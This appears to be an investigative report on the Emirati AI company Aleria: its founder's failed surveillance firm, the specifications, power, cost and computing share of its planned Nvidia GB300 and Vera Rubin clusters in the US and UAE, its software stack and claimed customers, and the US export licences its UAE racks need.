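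Altrnativ no longer operates. A French court put it into liquidation in early 2026, according to Intelligence Online's *Au cœur de la faillite du groupe de cybersurveillance français Altrnativ* (2026). A liquidator sells the company's assets and divides the money among its creditors. By late November some creditors feared that the liquidator would not recover enough and were considering other ways to get their money back.

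Intelligence Online's summary does not specify those other ways. Creditors of a failed company sometimes pursue its former managers, so Leandri could face legal trouble. Aleria is a separate company and would not normally owe Altrnativ's debts. Start-ups often fail for reasons unrelated to misconduct.

Still, the liquidation came only weeks before Aleria announced its American expansion, and it shows why the L.L.C. structure matters. Altrnativ's creditors have a claim on the company but fear it has too little to pay them. Without a guarantee from IHC, Aleria's customers could end up in the same position.

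### Why this matters for sensitive data

Aleria can reply that its customers don't have to trust it, because their records can stay on machines they own. This is a good answer, but only about the hardware.

But somebody has to write, repair and update the software. Software that runs an AI system usually needs permission to read the data the system processes. A supplier that can install updates or log in remotely for repairs could copy that data, or be pressured to let someone else copy it. By Leandri's own argument about control of software, customers should look most closely at Aleria's programs and the people who manage the company.

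A security ministry may regard Leandri's years in surveillance as relevant experience. A hospital or a foreign government would have more reason to worry, because his record shows that he has been willing to work both for and against privacy, and at times to leave partners responsible for how the work was used. None of this proves that Aleria has misused a customer's data, and no one has publicly alleged that it has.

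A cautious customer could address much of the risk through the contract. It could hold the encryption keys itself, block the system's outgoing connections, and have independent engineers inspect each update before installing it. A third party could keep a copy of the source code, so that the customer could keep using the system if Aleria failed, as Altrnativ did. The customer could also ask for a written list of Aleria's shareholders.

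## How do the machines work, and how much computing power do they add?

The first 8,640 GPUs that Aleria announced for the United States would match about 21,800 of Nvidia's H100s, an older chip that the industry often uses as a unit of computing power. The 28 racks for the UAE would match about 17,800, although they hold less than a quarter as many GPUs. Aleria published neither figure, but both can be calculated from Nvidia's specifications. The specifications also suggest that a 25-megawatt data centre could run the first 8,640 GPUs but not 16,000 at full power.

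### Inside a rack

The American chips are almost certainly going into GB300 NVL72 racks. Aleria calls them "Grace Blackwell Ultra" GPUs, and the GB300 pairs GPUs with Grace CPUs.

Lenovo, which sells its own version of the rack, lists 18 flat trays with four GPUs and two CPUs each (72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in total) and nine trays of switches, which route data between the GPUs. Copper wires at the back connect every GPU to every switch tray, so data can travel from one GPU to any other through a single switch. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, says an NVL72 rack has about 5,000 cables with a total length of two miles.

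These connections, which Nvidia calls NVLink, are the main reason to sell a whole rack as one computer. Each Blackwell Ultra GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make it up, takes up about 500 gigabytes even in a very compact format, so software has to split it across GPUs. The GPUs calculate their parts of a layer and exchange results before starting the next layer, and they repeat this process for every token, the short unit of text that a model processes or generates. With slow connections, the expensive chips would be idle much of the time.

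Many of the largest models use a design called mixture of experts, which creates even more of this traffic. Such a model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and saves calculation by sending each token to only a few of them. But the experts sit on different GPUs, so data constantly moves around the rack. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis says this is why Nvidia's previous rack, the GB200 NVL72, is the dominant system for running large models of this type. A model's experts can spread over dozens of GPUs in the rack without using the slower network outside it.

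Besides feeding data to the GPUs, the CPUs provide extra memory. According to Nvidia, a GB300 rack has 20 terabytes of GPU memory and 17 terabytes of CPU memory, but the GPU memory is about 40 times faster. Software therefore keeps the model in GPU memory and can move less urgent data, such as the history of a paused conversation, to CPU memory.

Lenovo rates the rack at 135 kilowatts, with peaks of up to 155. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat inside one cabinet, far more than fans alone could remove. Pumps push water through metal plates on the hottest chips, which removes about 90 per cent of the heat, and fans remove the rest.

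### What changes with Vera Rubin

The UAE's racks have the same basic layout with newer chips. A computer can store each number in a model using eight bits, which gives more precision, or four bits, which takes half the memory and allows faster calculation. Developers of leading models mostly train with 8-bit numbers and often run the finished model with 4-bit numbers. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.

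| Per rack | GB300 NVL72 (United States) | Vera Rubin NVL72 (UAE) |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 20 TB | 20.7 TB |
| CPU memory | 17 TB | 54 TB |
| Speed of GPU memory | 576 TB/s | 1,400–1,580 TB/s |
| Total NVLink speed | 130 TB/s | 216–260 TB/s |
| 8-bit calculation | 360 petaflops | 1,260 petaflops |
| 4-bit calculation | 1,080 petaflops | 2,520 petaflops |
| Power | 135–155 kW | About 190–230 kW |

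A Vera Rubin rack has about as much GPU memory as a GB300 rack, so it cannot hold a much larger model, but it can run the same model much faster. Running speed depends on memory speed as well as calculation speed, because a GPU has to read the relevant parts of the model from memory each time it produces a token.

The table gives ranges for Vera Rubin's memory and NVLink speeds because Nvidia's pages give different figures. Nvidia published the higher figures in a June 2026 datasheet, and the higher memory speed also appears in NVIDIA's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72*, the page for the version that Aleria plans to install. By November, Nvidia had lowered the figures on its general product page by 11 per cent for memory and 17 per cent for NVLink. Nvidia warns that the specifications may change, so the racks that reach the UAE could differ from either set of figures.

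The power figures come from companies that build the racks. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a design guide from the American server maker Supermicro, allows for 227 kilowatts of cooling per rack. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, from the French server maker 2CRSi, gives about 190 to 230 kilowatts or more per rack. Nvidia's planning figure of 40,000 GPUs per 100 megawatts works out at 180 kilowatts per rack, but it assumes a very large facility that follows Nvidia's design.

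On these numbers, a Vera Rubin rack does roughly 2 to 2.5 times as much 8-bit calculation per kilowatt as a GB300 rack, and about 1.5 times as much 4-bit calculation. Nvidia advertises a much larger gain, up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt. Faster memory and better software could explain part of the difference, but Nvidia's comparison is with the older GB200, on one AI model. A customer choosing between Aleria's two kinds of machine therefore shouldn't expect a tenfold improvement.

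Nvidia designed the Vera Rubin rack to be cooled entirely by liquid, with water that can be as warm as 45°C when it enters. In a mild climate, outdoor fans can cool water to that temperature without refrigeration. But the fans need air several degrees cooler than the water, and summer afternoons in Abu Dhabi often exceed 40°C, so Aleria would probably need some extra cooling for part of the year.

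### Connecting the racks and supplying data

NVLink connects GPUs only within a rack. To connect the racks, Aleria plans to use two Nvidia networks, Quantum-X800 InfiniBand and Spectrum-X Ethernet. InfiniBand is a supercomputer network with very short delays. Ethernet is the standard that offices and internet companies use, and Spectrum-X is Nvidia's version for AI. Either can link the GPUs. A common arrangement uses InfiniBand for traffic between GPUs and Ethernet for storage and management, but Aleria did not describe its own arrangement.

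Each GPU in a GB300 rack connects to the outside network at 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second. NVLink, the connection inside the rack, is about nine times as fast. Vera Rubin racks have two of these outside connections per GPU, but their NVLink is also faster, so a large gap remains. Engineers therefore try to keep the most frequent exchanges inside a rack. In training, for example, each rack can work on different text, and the racks then combine their adjustments to the model over the slower network.

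Nvidia's standard design for a large cluster groups racks in blocks of eight. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, which covers the GB200 generation, describes clusters of 128 or more racks. Aleria's 8,640 GPUs would fill exactly 15 such blocks, which is further evidence that the number refers to a specific set of machines. Vera Rubin also comes in blocks of eight, according to Lockwood, so the UAE's 28 racks would make three and a half blocks. Aleria might build one half-size block, or divide the racks among several customers.

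DDN's storage holds everything that does not fit in the racks' memory, including training data, customers' documents and spare copies of models. During long training runs, the software also regularly saves a snapshot of the unfinished model there, so that a breakdown loses hours of work instead of weeks. A snapshot of a trillion-parameter model can exceed 10 terabytes, and thousands of GPUs can sit idle while saving it to slow storage. In Aleria's release, DDN promised "multi-petabyte" systems, meaning several thousand terabytes. Neither company gave an exact size or speed, so it is impossible to check whether the storage suits the number of GPUs.

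### Converting the chips to H100s

An H100-equivalent expresses a chip's computing power as a number of H100s. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a common way to calculate this number, which is to divide the chip's maximum speed with 8-bit numbers by the H100's 1.979 petaflops. A Blackwell Ultra GPU runs at 5 petaflops and counts as 2.527 H100s, while a Rubin GPU runs at 17.5 petaflops and counts as 8.843.

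- The first American batch has 8,640 GPUs in 120 racks. Multiplying by 2.527 gives about 21,800 H100-equivalents.
- The full American plan has 16,000 GPUs, or about 222 racks, which gives 40,400.
- The UAE's 28 racks hold 2,016 GPUs, which gives 17,800 when multiplied by 8.843.

Each of these 2,016 GPUs contains two large pieces of silicon. Some early material on Vera Rubin counted the pieces separately and called the rack NVL144, so a report of 4,032 chips for the UAE would describe the same machines.

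A conflict in the specifications could double the American total. Nvidia's page for the DGX version of the GB300 lists the rack's 8-bit speed as 720 petaflops "without sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut that lets the chip skip some calculations if enough of a model's numbers are zero, in a fixed pattern. It doubles the advertised speed, but most uses of AI cannot benefit from it. If 720 petaflops were the speed without the shortcut, the first 8,640 GPUs would equal 43,700 H100s.

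The label is very probably a mistake. SemiAnalysis lists 5 petaflops for each GPU in the previous rack, or 360 for all 72, and its *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* reports that the 8-bit speed did not change in the new rack. Lockwood also gives 360 petaflops for a GB300 rack.

### How much of the computing power is in each country?

The UAE's share depends heavily on the measure used. It is highest in H100-equivalents, because Rubin's largest improvement over Blackwell Ultra is in 8-bit calculation.

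| Measure | UAE share with 8,640 GPUs in the US | UAE share with 16,000 in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit calculation (H100-equivalents) | 45% | 31% |
| 4-bit calculation | 35% | 23% |
| Speed of GPU memory | 36% | 23% |
| Number of GPUs, or amount of GPU memory | 19% | 11% |

For answering users' requests, 4-bit calculation speed and memory speed are probably better guides. By either measure, the UAE would have a little over a third of the computing power at first and less than a quarter if Aleria completed its American plan. The table leaves out the GB300 machines that Aleria announced for the UAE in October 2025 because their number is unknown. Matching the 8-bit speed of the 28 Vera Rubin racks would take about 98 GB300 racks, so a small order would not change the UAE's share much.

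### Can a 25-megawatt data centre run the American chips?

Aleria did not say whether its 25 megawatts refer to IT power (the electricity available to the computers) or to power for the whole site, including cooling.

Lenovo puts each rack at 135 kilowatts, so 120 racks need 16.2 megawatts. Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, which brings the total to 18.5 megawatts. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, gives 220 megawatts for a cluster of 110,000 GB300 processors in a stock market filing quoted in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. That is 2 kilowatts per processor, so 8,640 GPUs would need 19.7 megawatts with the same 14 per cent added.

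The first batch of 8,640 GPUs fits easily if the 25 megawatts are IT power, but may or may not fit if they cover the whole site. Epoch assumes that a data centre's maximum demand exceeds its IT power by 20 per cent for giants such as Google and by 40 per cent for most other companies. Aleria would then need between 22 and 28 megawatts. This is close enough to 25 to suggest that someone planned the site around the first batch, although this is a guess.

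The full 16,000 GPUs would not fit under either reading. SemiAnalysis rates a Blackwell Ultra GPU at 1,400 watts, so the GPUs alone would use 22.4 megawatts. The racks would need 30 megawatts. With the other equipment, IT power would come to 34 to 37 megawatts, and the whole site would need 41 to 51.

An operator can stay within the limit by setting GPUs to use less power than their rating, though this slows them somewhat. Epoch AI also estimates that data centres use on average 60 to 80 per cent of their maximum power, which for 16,000 GPUs would be roughly 21 to 29 megawatts. But a large training run keeps all the GPUs busy at once, so Aleria couldn't rely on the average. Aleria is more likely to expand the data centre or add a second one, and it did say that the deployment could grow.

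According to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Dalton 1 & 2*, an existing data centre in Georgia has 28 megawatts of IT power and 32,000 H100-equivalents, or about 12,700 GPUs if, as Epoch believes, it uses the same generation of chip. At the same ratio, 25 megawatts would support about 11,300 GPUs, well over 8,640 and far fewer than 16,000. The comparison isn't fully independent, because Epoch estimated Dalton's computing power from its electricity supply. The SpaceX filing is stronger evidence, because SpaceX knows how many chips it has.

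The UAE's part needs much less electricity. Its 28 racks would use about 6 to 7 megawatts, at 190 to 230 kilowatts per rack plus 14 per cent. Supermicro's guide allows 5 megawatts for every 16 racks, or nearly 9 for all 28. That figure probably includes cooling and some spare capacity. Even 9 megawatts is less than a twentieth of the capacity of Stargate UAE's first phase.

### What would the machines cost?

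No price is public. Epoch estimates that AI data centres in general cost $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for computers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and power equipment. Applying these figures to Aleria's machines gives the following rough estimates.

| | IT power | Computers and networks | Total with buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 8,640 GPUs (US) | 18–20 MW | About $0.5 billion | $0.7–0.75 billion |
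| All 16,000 GPUs (US) | 34–37 MW | $0.9–0.95 billion | $1.3–1.4 billion |
| 28 Vera Rubin racks (UAE) | 6–7 MW | $0.16–0.19 billion | $0.23–0.28 billion |

The first American batch and the UAE racks together would cost about $1 billion, and the full plan would cost $1.5 billion to $1.7 billion. If Aleria rents space in existing data centres, it would initially need only $650 million to $700 million for the computers and networks.

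These ranges are narrower than the real uncertainty. Epoch uses the same cost per gigawatt for every chip, but prices vary with the hardware and the buyer's bargaining power. The calculation implies about $4 million for each GB300 rack and $6 million to $7 million for each Vera Rubin rack, including a share of the network. A new product in heavy demand could easily cost more. With a margin of a third either way, the initial plan would cost between $0.7 billion and $1.3 billion.

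Epoch's estimate of $1.1 billion for Dalton, or about $87,000 per GPU, is in the same range, but it comes from the same cost model, so it is not separate confirmation.

### What models could each site run and train?

Either site could easily run even a very large model. Stored as 4-bit numbers, a trillion-parameter model takes up about half a terabyte, or a fortieth of one rack's GPU memory. A model ten times larger would need a quarter of that memory. The remaining memory holds users' text and the model's intermediate results from processing it, so its size limits how many people can use the model at once.

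The 28 racks in the UAE could therefore serve 28 organisations, each with its own rack and its own copy of a trillion-parameter model. This would suit customers who do not want to share machines. The hospital that summarises patient records would need one rack at most.

Training takes far more computing. A common rule of thumb is that it requires six calculations per parameter for each token of training text. Another is that a model needs about 20 tokens per parameter. Suppose the GPUs reach 35 per cent of their maximum 8-bit speed, which is reasonable for a well-run cluster, and train a single model for 90 days.

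The first American batch could then train a model with about a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The full 16,000 GPUs could train one with about 1.35 trillion parameters. The UAE racks could train a model with roughly 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. These sizes are for a model that uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model could have many more parameters for the same amount of calculation.

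The UAE's 28 racks could train a capable model from scratch, but doing so would make them unavailable to customers for three months. Aleria has announced no such training run. Adapting an existing model with a customer's own data would take a small fraction of the computing power.

The leading AI companies have far more computing power. Colossus 2, for example, has 1.1 million H100-equivalents and could do the UAE racks' 90 days of calculation in about a day and a half. Nvidia's datasheet includes a chart of how many GPUs it would take to train an example of a future leading model, with 10 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens of training text, in one month. The chart's scale runs from 4,000 to 128,000 GPUs. Aleria would have 2,016, about half the lowest number.

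Aleria could not easily combine the two sites to train one larger model, because the sites would have to exchange huge amounts of data across continents.

### One of the world's most powerful sovereign systems?

In March, The National wrote that Aleria was building "one of the world's most powerful sovereign artificial intelligence systems". The newspaper gave no ranking or measurement for this claim, and the numbers do not support it.

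| Site or project | H100-equivalents | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, Abu Dhabi | About 10,000 | Announced November 2025 |
| Aleria, UAE | 17,800 | Planned |
| Aleria, US, first 8,640 GPUs | 21,800 | Announced |
| CoreWeave Dalton, US | 32,000 | Operating |
| Aleria, both countries, full plan | 58,000 | Planned |
| Japan's national project | 243,000 | Announced July 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 250,000 | Under construction |
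| Colossus 2, US | 1,112,000 | Operating |

Aleria's racks would add substantially to Abu Dhabi's computing power. Oracle's cluster there has about 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s if they have the same 8-bit speed as the chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks. Aleria's 28 racks would have nearly twice as much computing power with half as many GPUs.

Aleria's UAE racks would equal 7 per cent of the computing power projected for Stargate UAE's first phase and less than 1 per cent of that projected for the full gigawatt. Epoch AI projects 250,000 H100-equivalents for the first phase and 2 million for the full gigawatt. American companies will operate Stargate UAE, so Leandri could reasonably say that it isn't sovereign as he uses the word.

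Other national projects are also much larger. Japan's 27,500 Rubin GPUs would have four times the power of Aleria's full plan across both countries. According to Patel and colleagues, the Saudi AI company Humain planned to begin in 2026 with an order for 18,000 GB300s. These would equal about 45,000 H100s. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Humain has since planned another 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer. The remaining 34 megawatts are about five times what Aleria's UAE racks would use.

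The world's largest data centres are even further ahead. Colossus 2, with 946 megawatts of IT power, was the largest in September 2026. By November, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had passed it with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Epoch warns that its power estimates can be off by a factor of 1.4 or occasionally more, but an error of that size would not bring Aleria close. Aleria's full plan would provide less computing power than the largest single site of August 2024, a Google data centre with 80,000 H100-equivalents.

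Epoch AI estimated that chipmakers had delivered roughly 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide by late 2025. The UAE racks would add about 0.1 per cent to that total. They will also shrink relative to the largest site while Aleria waits for delivery, because the record size has been doubling every seven months.

The National's phrase might be defensible if "sovereign" is defined so narrowly that it excludes most national projects, or if the phrase refers to how modern each rack is, since Vera Rubin was Nvidia's most advanced rack when Aleria announced its plan. A more accurate description would be a mid-sized cluster of very good machines, large enough to run the biggest models for dozens of government departments or companies.

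## What does Aleria provide on top of the chips, and who uses it?

Nvidia sells similar racks to many other buyers, so Aleria has to stand out through its software. "Customers do not receive GPUs," Aleria wrote in its March 2026 release, promising a complete service that governments and companies could run without their own machine learning experts. An Emirati telecoms company sells a version of the software from 99 dirhams (about $27) a month. But Nvidia and other partners supply much of the underlying technology, and the best-documented customer is IHC, the group in which Aleria developed.

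### Five layers, of which the release lists four

| Layer in the release | What it does | Nvidia tools named |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud/GPU Orchestration | Divides the GPUs among jobs and runs the models | Dynamo, NIM |
| Big Data Fusion | Collects, processes and searches a customer's data | cuDF, cuVS |
| Agentic Platform | Builds AI agents | NeMo |
| Industry and Consumer SuperApp | Gives employees and citizens applications to use | None |

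Aleria probably merged two layers, industry applications and a consumer app, into the last item. Counting them separately would give five layers. DC Post MEA printed the same list, so the error was almost certainly in Aleria's own text.

Orchestration matters because idle GPUs cost nearly as much as busy ones. A bank might need 40 GPUs to answer staff questions during the day but only four at night, when the software can assign the other 36 to a job that indexes documents.

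For the data layer, Aleria advertises Aleria Sources, which copies information from a customer's existing systems and converts it into a usable form. It has more than 400 connectors, small programs that each read one kind of system. Aleria also claims that the product is 150 times faster, but doesn't say what it is being compared to.

The applications are mostly for office work. Aleria lists eight modules, covering the boardroom, human resources, law, finance, investment, procurement, marketing, and IT and safety. They draft contracts, score job applicants and compare suppliers' bids.

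### One question, step by step

Suppose an official asks which of a ministry's road contracts went over budget last year, and what reasons the contractors gave. The amounts are in tables and the reasons are in thousands of letters. Aleria has not published its design, but the tools it names would normally work together like this:

1. **Preparation.** Before anyone asks a question, connectors copy the ministry's files. Software cuts the letters into passages of a few hundred words, and a small AI model turns each passage into a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers, called a vector. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors even if they share few words.
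2. **Planning.** An agent, which is a language model with permission to use other programs, splits the question into a calculation and a search. NeMo is Nvidia's toolkit for building agents. Engineers use it to adapt a model to a task, test its answers and limit what it may do, so most of NeMo's work comes before the official types anything.
3. **Calculation.** cuDF processes tables on GPUs. It matches each contract to its payments, adds them up and keeps the contracts whose total exceeds the budget. An ordinary computer could do this for a few thousand contracts. cuDF is more useful with many millions of rows.
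4. **Search.** The system turns the question into a vector too, and cuVS looks for the passages with the closest vectors. A common measure of closeness is to multiply the two lists number by number, add up the results and divide by the lengths of both vectors. Doing this for ten million passages would take about ten billion multiplications. cuVS can avoid most of them by linking each passage to its nearest neighbours in advance and following the links towards the best matches. This shortcut occasionally misses one.
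5. **Writing.** The agent gives a language model the question, the totals and the best passages. NIM packages a model with the software needed to run it, so that other programs can send it requests in a standard format. Dynamo spreads the requests over many GPUs. It can use some GPUs to read the prompt, which mainly takes calculation speed, and others to write the answer, which depends more on memory speed.
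6. **Checking.** The official receives an answer with references to the letters.

References help the official notice when the model has misread a letter, but they do not show whether the search missed one. The system must also check permissions before it searches, or a junior employee could receive passages from a confidential file. Aleria does not appear to have published accuracy tests, which a ministry would need before relying on the system's answers.

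### Which parts are Aleria's own?

Aleria's system is built on American chips and tools, so Leandri's claim to The National that "everything is made in the UAE" cannot be literally true. Nvidia's cuDF, cuVS and Dynamo are free to download, so competitors can use them too. A customer who wants full control has to consider Nvidia's software as well as its chips.

Aleria has had other partners besides DDN. In October 2025 it said that a company called Open Innovation would provide the orchestration layer. The March release describes that layer without mentioning Open Innovation, so Aleria may have replaced the company or just left out its name. Aleria and Tawasal, Leandri's former company, together developed Aleria's Super App, which combines messaging with AI. Intelligence Online reports that Tawasal's own app has since closed. It is unclear whether the Super App still relies on Tawasal's technology.

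Aleria provides the remaining pieces, namely the connectors and ready-made applications, and makes all the parts work together. This is valuable because large organisations often have incompatible systems built up over decades, and an AI model is of little use to them until someone connects it to their data.

Aleria has not disclosed which AI models it runs. *Automate legal research*, a sales page from early 2026 by the telecoms company Etisalat, stated that Aleria "uses its own proprietary LLM" (large language model). The page still contained an editor's query about where to put a link, so it seems not to have been checked carefully. Etisalat's newer page drops the statement and calls Aleria "a pre-trained model", a term that applies to nearly every language model. IHC and the free-zone operator IFZA refer to "action models", meaning models that operate other software, but don't give a name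 or size either.

Aleria probably adapted one or more open-weight models, which their developers publish for others to download and modify. Some companies call an adapted model proprietary. A company this young could also have trained a modest model from scratch, but Aleria's use of NIM suggests adaptation, since Nvidia offers many open-weight models in that form, though NIM can also run a customer's own. Buyers have reason to ask which models Aleria used, because models differ in the quality of their Arabic, their licence terms and their country of origin, such as the United States or China.

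### Who has confirmed using it?

DDN says Aleria has more than 1,000 customers, in fields from banking to mining, but that number means little unless we know how large they are. If each had one basic subscription at 99 dirhams a month, they would bring in about $320,000 a year.

| Customer or partner | Confirmed by the customer? | Results | Link to IHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHC | Yes | None measured | Aleria developed inside it |
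| Aldar | Only indirectly | Time savings, according to Aleria | An IHC company has been its largest shareholder |
| First Abu Dhabi Bank | No public confirmation found | $110 million saved, according to Aleria | Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both |
| IFZA | Yes, but only a memorandum | None yet | Signed at IHC's venue in Davos |
| Etisalat (reseller) | Yes | No sales figures | Not an IHC company |
| Government bodies | Unnamed | None published | Unknown |

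**IHC's board observer.** In May 2025 IHC (2025) presented Aiden Insight 2.0, an AI observer for its board of directors, developed with Aleria. A board observer normally attends meetings but does not vote. The software runs on IHC's own computers, combines the group's results with market news, and lets directors ask about a subsidiary or a single project. After the first quarter of 2025 it recommended better tax planning, disciplined spending and attention to risks in technology and energy.

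A competent finance director could have given the same advice. The software also recommended that IHC focus more on information technology and AI, which could benefit the AI company that helped build it. IHC did not report whether directors followed any of the recommendations or how often the software's answers were wrong. Still, IHC's announcement is good evidence that Aleria had a working product within months of its founding.

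Leandri's favourite example is Aldar, an Abu Dhabi property developer. He told The National that AI had cut the design work for new residential projects from "months and months" to between two days and a week, with immediate savings. DDN gives a similar figure, from four to six months down to days, and says Aleria connected Aldar's procurement, architecture and land systems to produce interactive proposals.

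DDN evidently got its information from Aleria, so the two accounts are not independent. They may also describe only part of the job. A proposal that shows what could fit on a plot takes much less work than a finished design, which engineers must check and the authorities must approve. Neither account gives the number of projects, the cost before and after, or how many proposals Aldar used.

Aldar does not seem to have confirmed the savings. Some of Aleria's product pages are at aleria.aldar.com, an address that only Aldar, or someone acting for it, could have created. Aldar has therefore very likely used the software, perhaps through its own installation, but the address is not evidence of whether Aldar benefited.

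DDN also says Aleria's system went through more than 180 gigabytes of documents in hours during procurement for the planned Disney park in Abu Dhabi. That speed is plausible for GPUs, but DDN does not say whether the system picked out the right bids.

**First Abu Dhabi Bank** would be the most impressive case if the bank confirmed it. According to DDN, the bank had 270 AI trials and moved to everyday use in departments including finance, law and security after Aleria replaced much of its cloud computing with machines on the bank's premises. The $110 million saving is Aleria's estimate, with no stated time period, and it is unclear whether Aleria subtracted the cost of the new machines. If it didn't, doing so could change the result completely, since $110 million would buy only about 27 GB300 racks at the rough prices estimated earlier.

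First Abu Dhabi Bank's *FAB accelerates enterprise AI adoption through group wide innovation and talent enablement* describes a data platform that covers more than 90 per cent of the bank's structured data, with AI agents on top. The platform resembles what Aleria sells, but the description doesn't name a supplier. The bank also uses other suppliers. Presight (2025), an AI company in the G42 group, announced a contract with the bank in December 2025 for customer analysis and resource planning.

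The **International Free Zone Authority (IFZA)** helps companies register in a Dubai free zone, an area with its own business rules. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Aleria during the World Economic Forum in Davos, probably in January 2026. IFZA's chairman, Martin Pedersen, said the two were "exploring" how AI could support governance and digital services, according to TahawulTech's *IFZA, Aleria to advance AI-driven digital services and intelligence capabilities*. A memorandum of this kind usually commits neither side to buy anything. This one shows interest from outside IHC, but it is not yet evidence that IFZA uses what Aleria provides.

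Etisalat, a telecoms company in the e& group, offers Aleria's agents to companies in the UAE as *Agentic AI*, under its own brand and on its own bills. This is the clearest sign that Aleria has business beyond IHC. The agents can summarise email, write reports, run code and query databases. A large company probably wouldn't put its name on a product that did not work at all, but the service may have few subscribers.

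This version runs as a shared online service rather than on the customer's own machines. Etisalat promises that data never leaves the country, but it also advertises connections to Google Drive and Microsoft's OneDrive, and an American company already holds any files a customer keeps there. To connect older systems, customers can paste their login details into the agent and let it set up the connection, which a careful ministry should probably forbid.

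Small subscriptions could not easily pay for the new machines either. At $27 a month, Aleria would need roughly 120,000 to 150,000 subscribers for four years to recover the estimated $160 million to $190 million cost of the UAE's computers and networks, not counting electricity, staff and Etisalat's share. Aleria therefore needs large customers, most obviously governments.

Aleria says that its systems already run "national workloads" in the UAE and serve government entities there and in the United States, but it has named none of them. Al Bayan repeated in August that the infrastructure was operating in both countries, also without naming a customer. Security agencies often insist on secrecy, so the lack of names does not prove that there are no customers. But a school authority or a transport department would have less reason for secrecy, and naming one would have helped Aleria a great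 deal.

The Abu Dhabi government's best-known AI programme uses suppliers other than Aleria. The emirate's Department of Government Enablement works with Oracle, Deloitte and G42's Core42 on a system that combines 160 AI tools, according to Nvidia. That system also runs on Nvidia's software. Aleria may have won separate work, but it is competing for government business with larger companies that can offer many of the same components.

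### The promised personal agent

In March 2026 Leandri described another product, an agent that would manage people's money, analyse their spending and advise them on loans and large purchases. It would use data from their bank accounts and daily activity, and act through their devices. He expected to release "something like this in the next couple of weeks or months".

There is no public sign that Aleria had released it by early December, more than eight months later. The existing products do not match the description. Aleria's "Personal" plan is for businesses new to AI and consists mainly of chat, document search and charts. Etisalat's version has phone apps and can manage a calendar, but only companies can buy it, and Etisalat lists no connection to personal bank accounts.

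An unannounced trial is possible. The delay would not be surprising, because banks would have to grant access to their customers' accounts, and a mistake by the agent could lose someone money. The closure of Tawasal may also have left Aleria without a ready-made way to reach consumers.

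## Have the machines been delivered, and what stands in the way?

By early December 2026, neither Aleria nor Nvidia had announced the delivery of any of the machines in the March plan, and no customer, landlord or official had publicly confirmed one. The 28 Vera Rubin racks for the UAE are very probably not running yet, because they need a US export licence and the big American cloud companies began using Vera Rubin only around the middle of the year. Some of the 8,640 Blackwell Ultra chips for the United States may be in place, since they need no licence and Nvidia was already selling that generation in March. But Aleria publicized its plans prominently and would have had good reason to announce the chips' arrival too.

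### What was "already operational" in August

CairoScene, however, gave the impression on 4 August that the new machines were already running. It listed the 16,000 chips and the 28 racks, then wrote that, according to the company, "the infrastructure" was already operational in both countries.

The claim goes back to the March release, in which Aleria described the systems it had before the expansion. In the copy that DC Post MEA published, Aleria wrote that the new machines would share the design of its "existing live deployments", and its chief executive, Eric Leandri, said the Vera Rubin systems were "to come". On 6 August, Al Bayan reported that Aleria's existing infrastructure was running in both countries, but it used the future tense for the new chips.

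Aleria probably has some older systems in the UAE, given IHC's own account of its board software. Aleria's claim about the United States has much less support, because the company has named no site, customer or quantity there, and in the same release Leandri said only that its infrastructure was "live in the UAE".

| Machines | Aleria's account | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 systems announced in October 2025 for the UAE | Acquired | Probably at least partly installed, number unknown |
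| Older systems in the United States | Operational | No site or customer named |
| 8,640 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, United States | Announced, no date | Probably ordered, delivery unconfirmed |
| Expansion to 16,000, United States | Planned | No sign of an order |
| 28 Vera Rubin racks, UAE | Planned, "to come" | Probably reserved, no public licence or delivery |

### Why the UAE's racks need a licence

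The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which AI chips need permission to be exported. It scores each chip by total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's speed in trillions of calculations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, using whichever bit length gives the highest result. Chips that score 4,800 or more are in the most tightly controlled category.

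Nvidia's older H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit calculations per second, so it scores about 15,800. A Blackwell Ultra GPU scores 60,000 and a Rubin GPU 140,000, both far above the threshold.

Since late 2023, BIS has required licences for advanced AI chips going to countries in Group D:4, a list that the US government drew up out of concern about missile technology and that includes the UAE. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the requirement to the whole world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

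By June 2026 there was still no replacement rule. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) describes the confusion this delay caused. Congress's audit office had also found that the announcement of non-enforcement could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. On 31 May, BIS clarified that companies with a Chinese parent still needed licences wherever they were located. This does not affect Aleria if its owners are Emirati, as seems likely.

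In practice, exports to the UAE still needed licences throughout this period, since American companies kept applying for them. A new rule removed any doubt on 19 November 2026 by restoring the older requirement for three country groups, including D:4. It also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

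For Aleria's 28 racks, the process would normally go like this:

1. **Someone applies.** This is usually the seller, so it could be Nvidia, a distributor or DDN, which offers to handle chip purchases for its own customers. Aleria would have to supply most of the information.
2. **The application identifies the buyer.** It covers the companies involved, the ultimate parent, the location of the machines and their intended use. Aleria would therefore have to tell the US government who its owners are, which it has not told the public.
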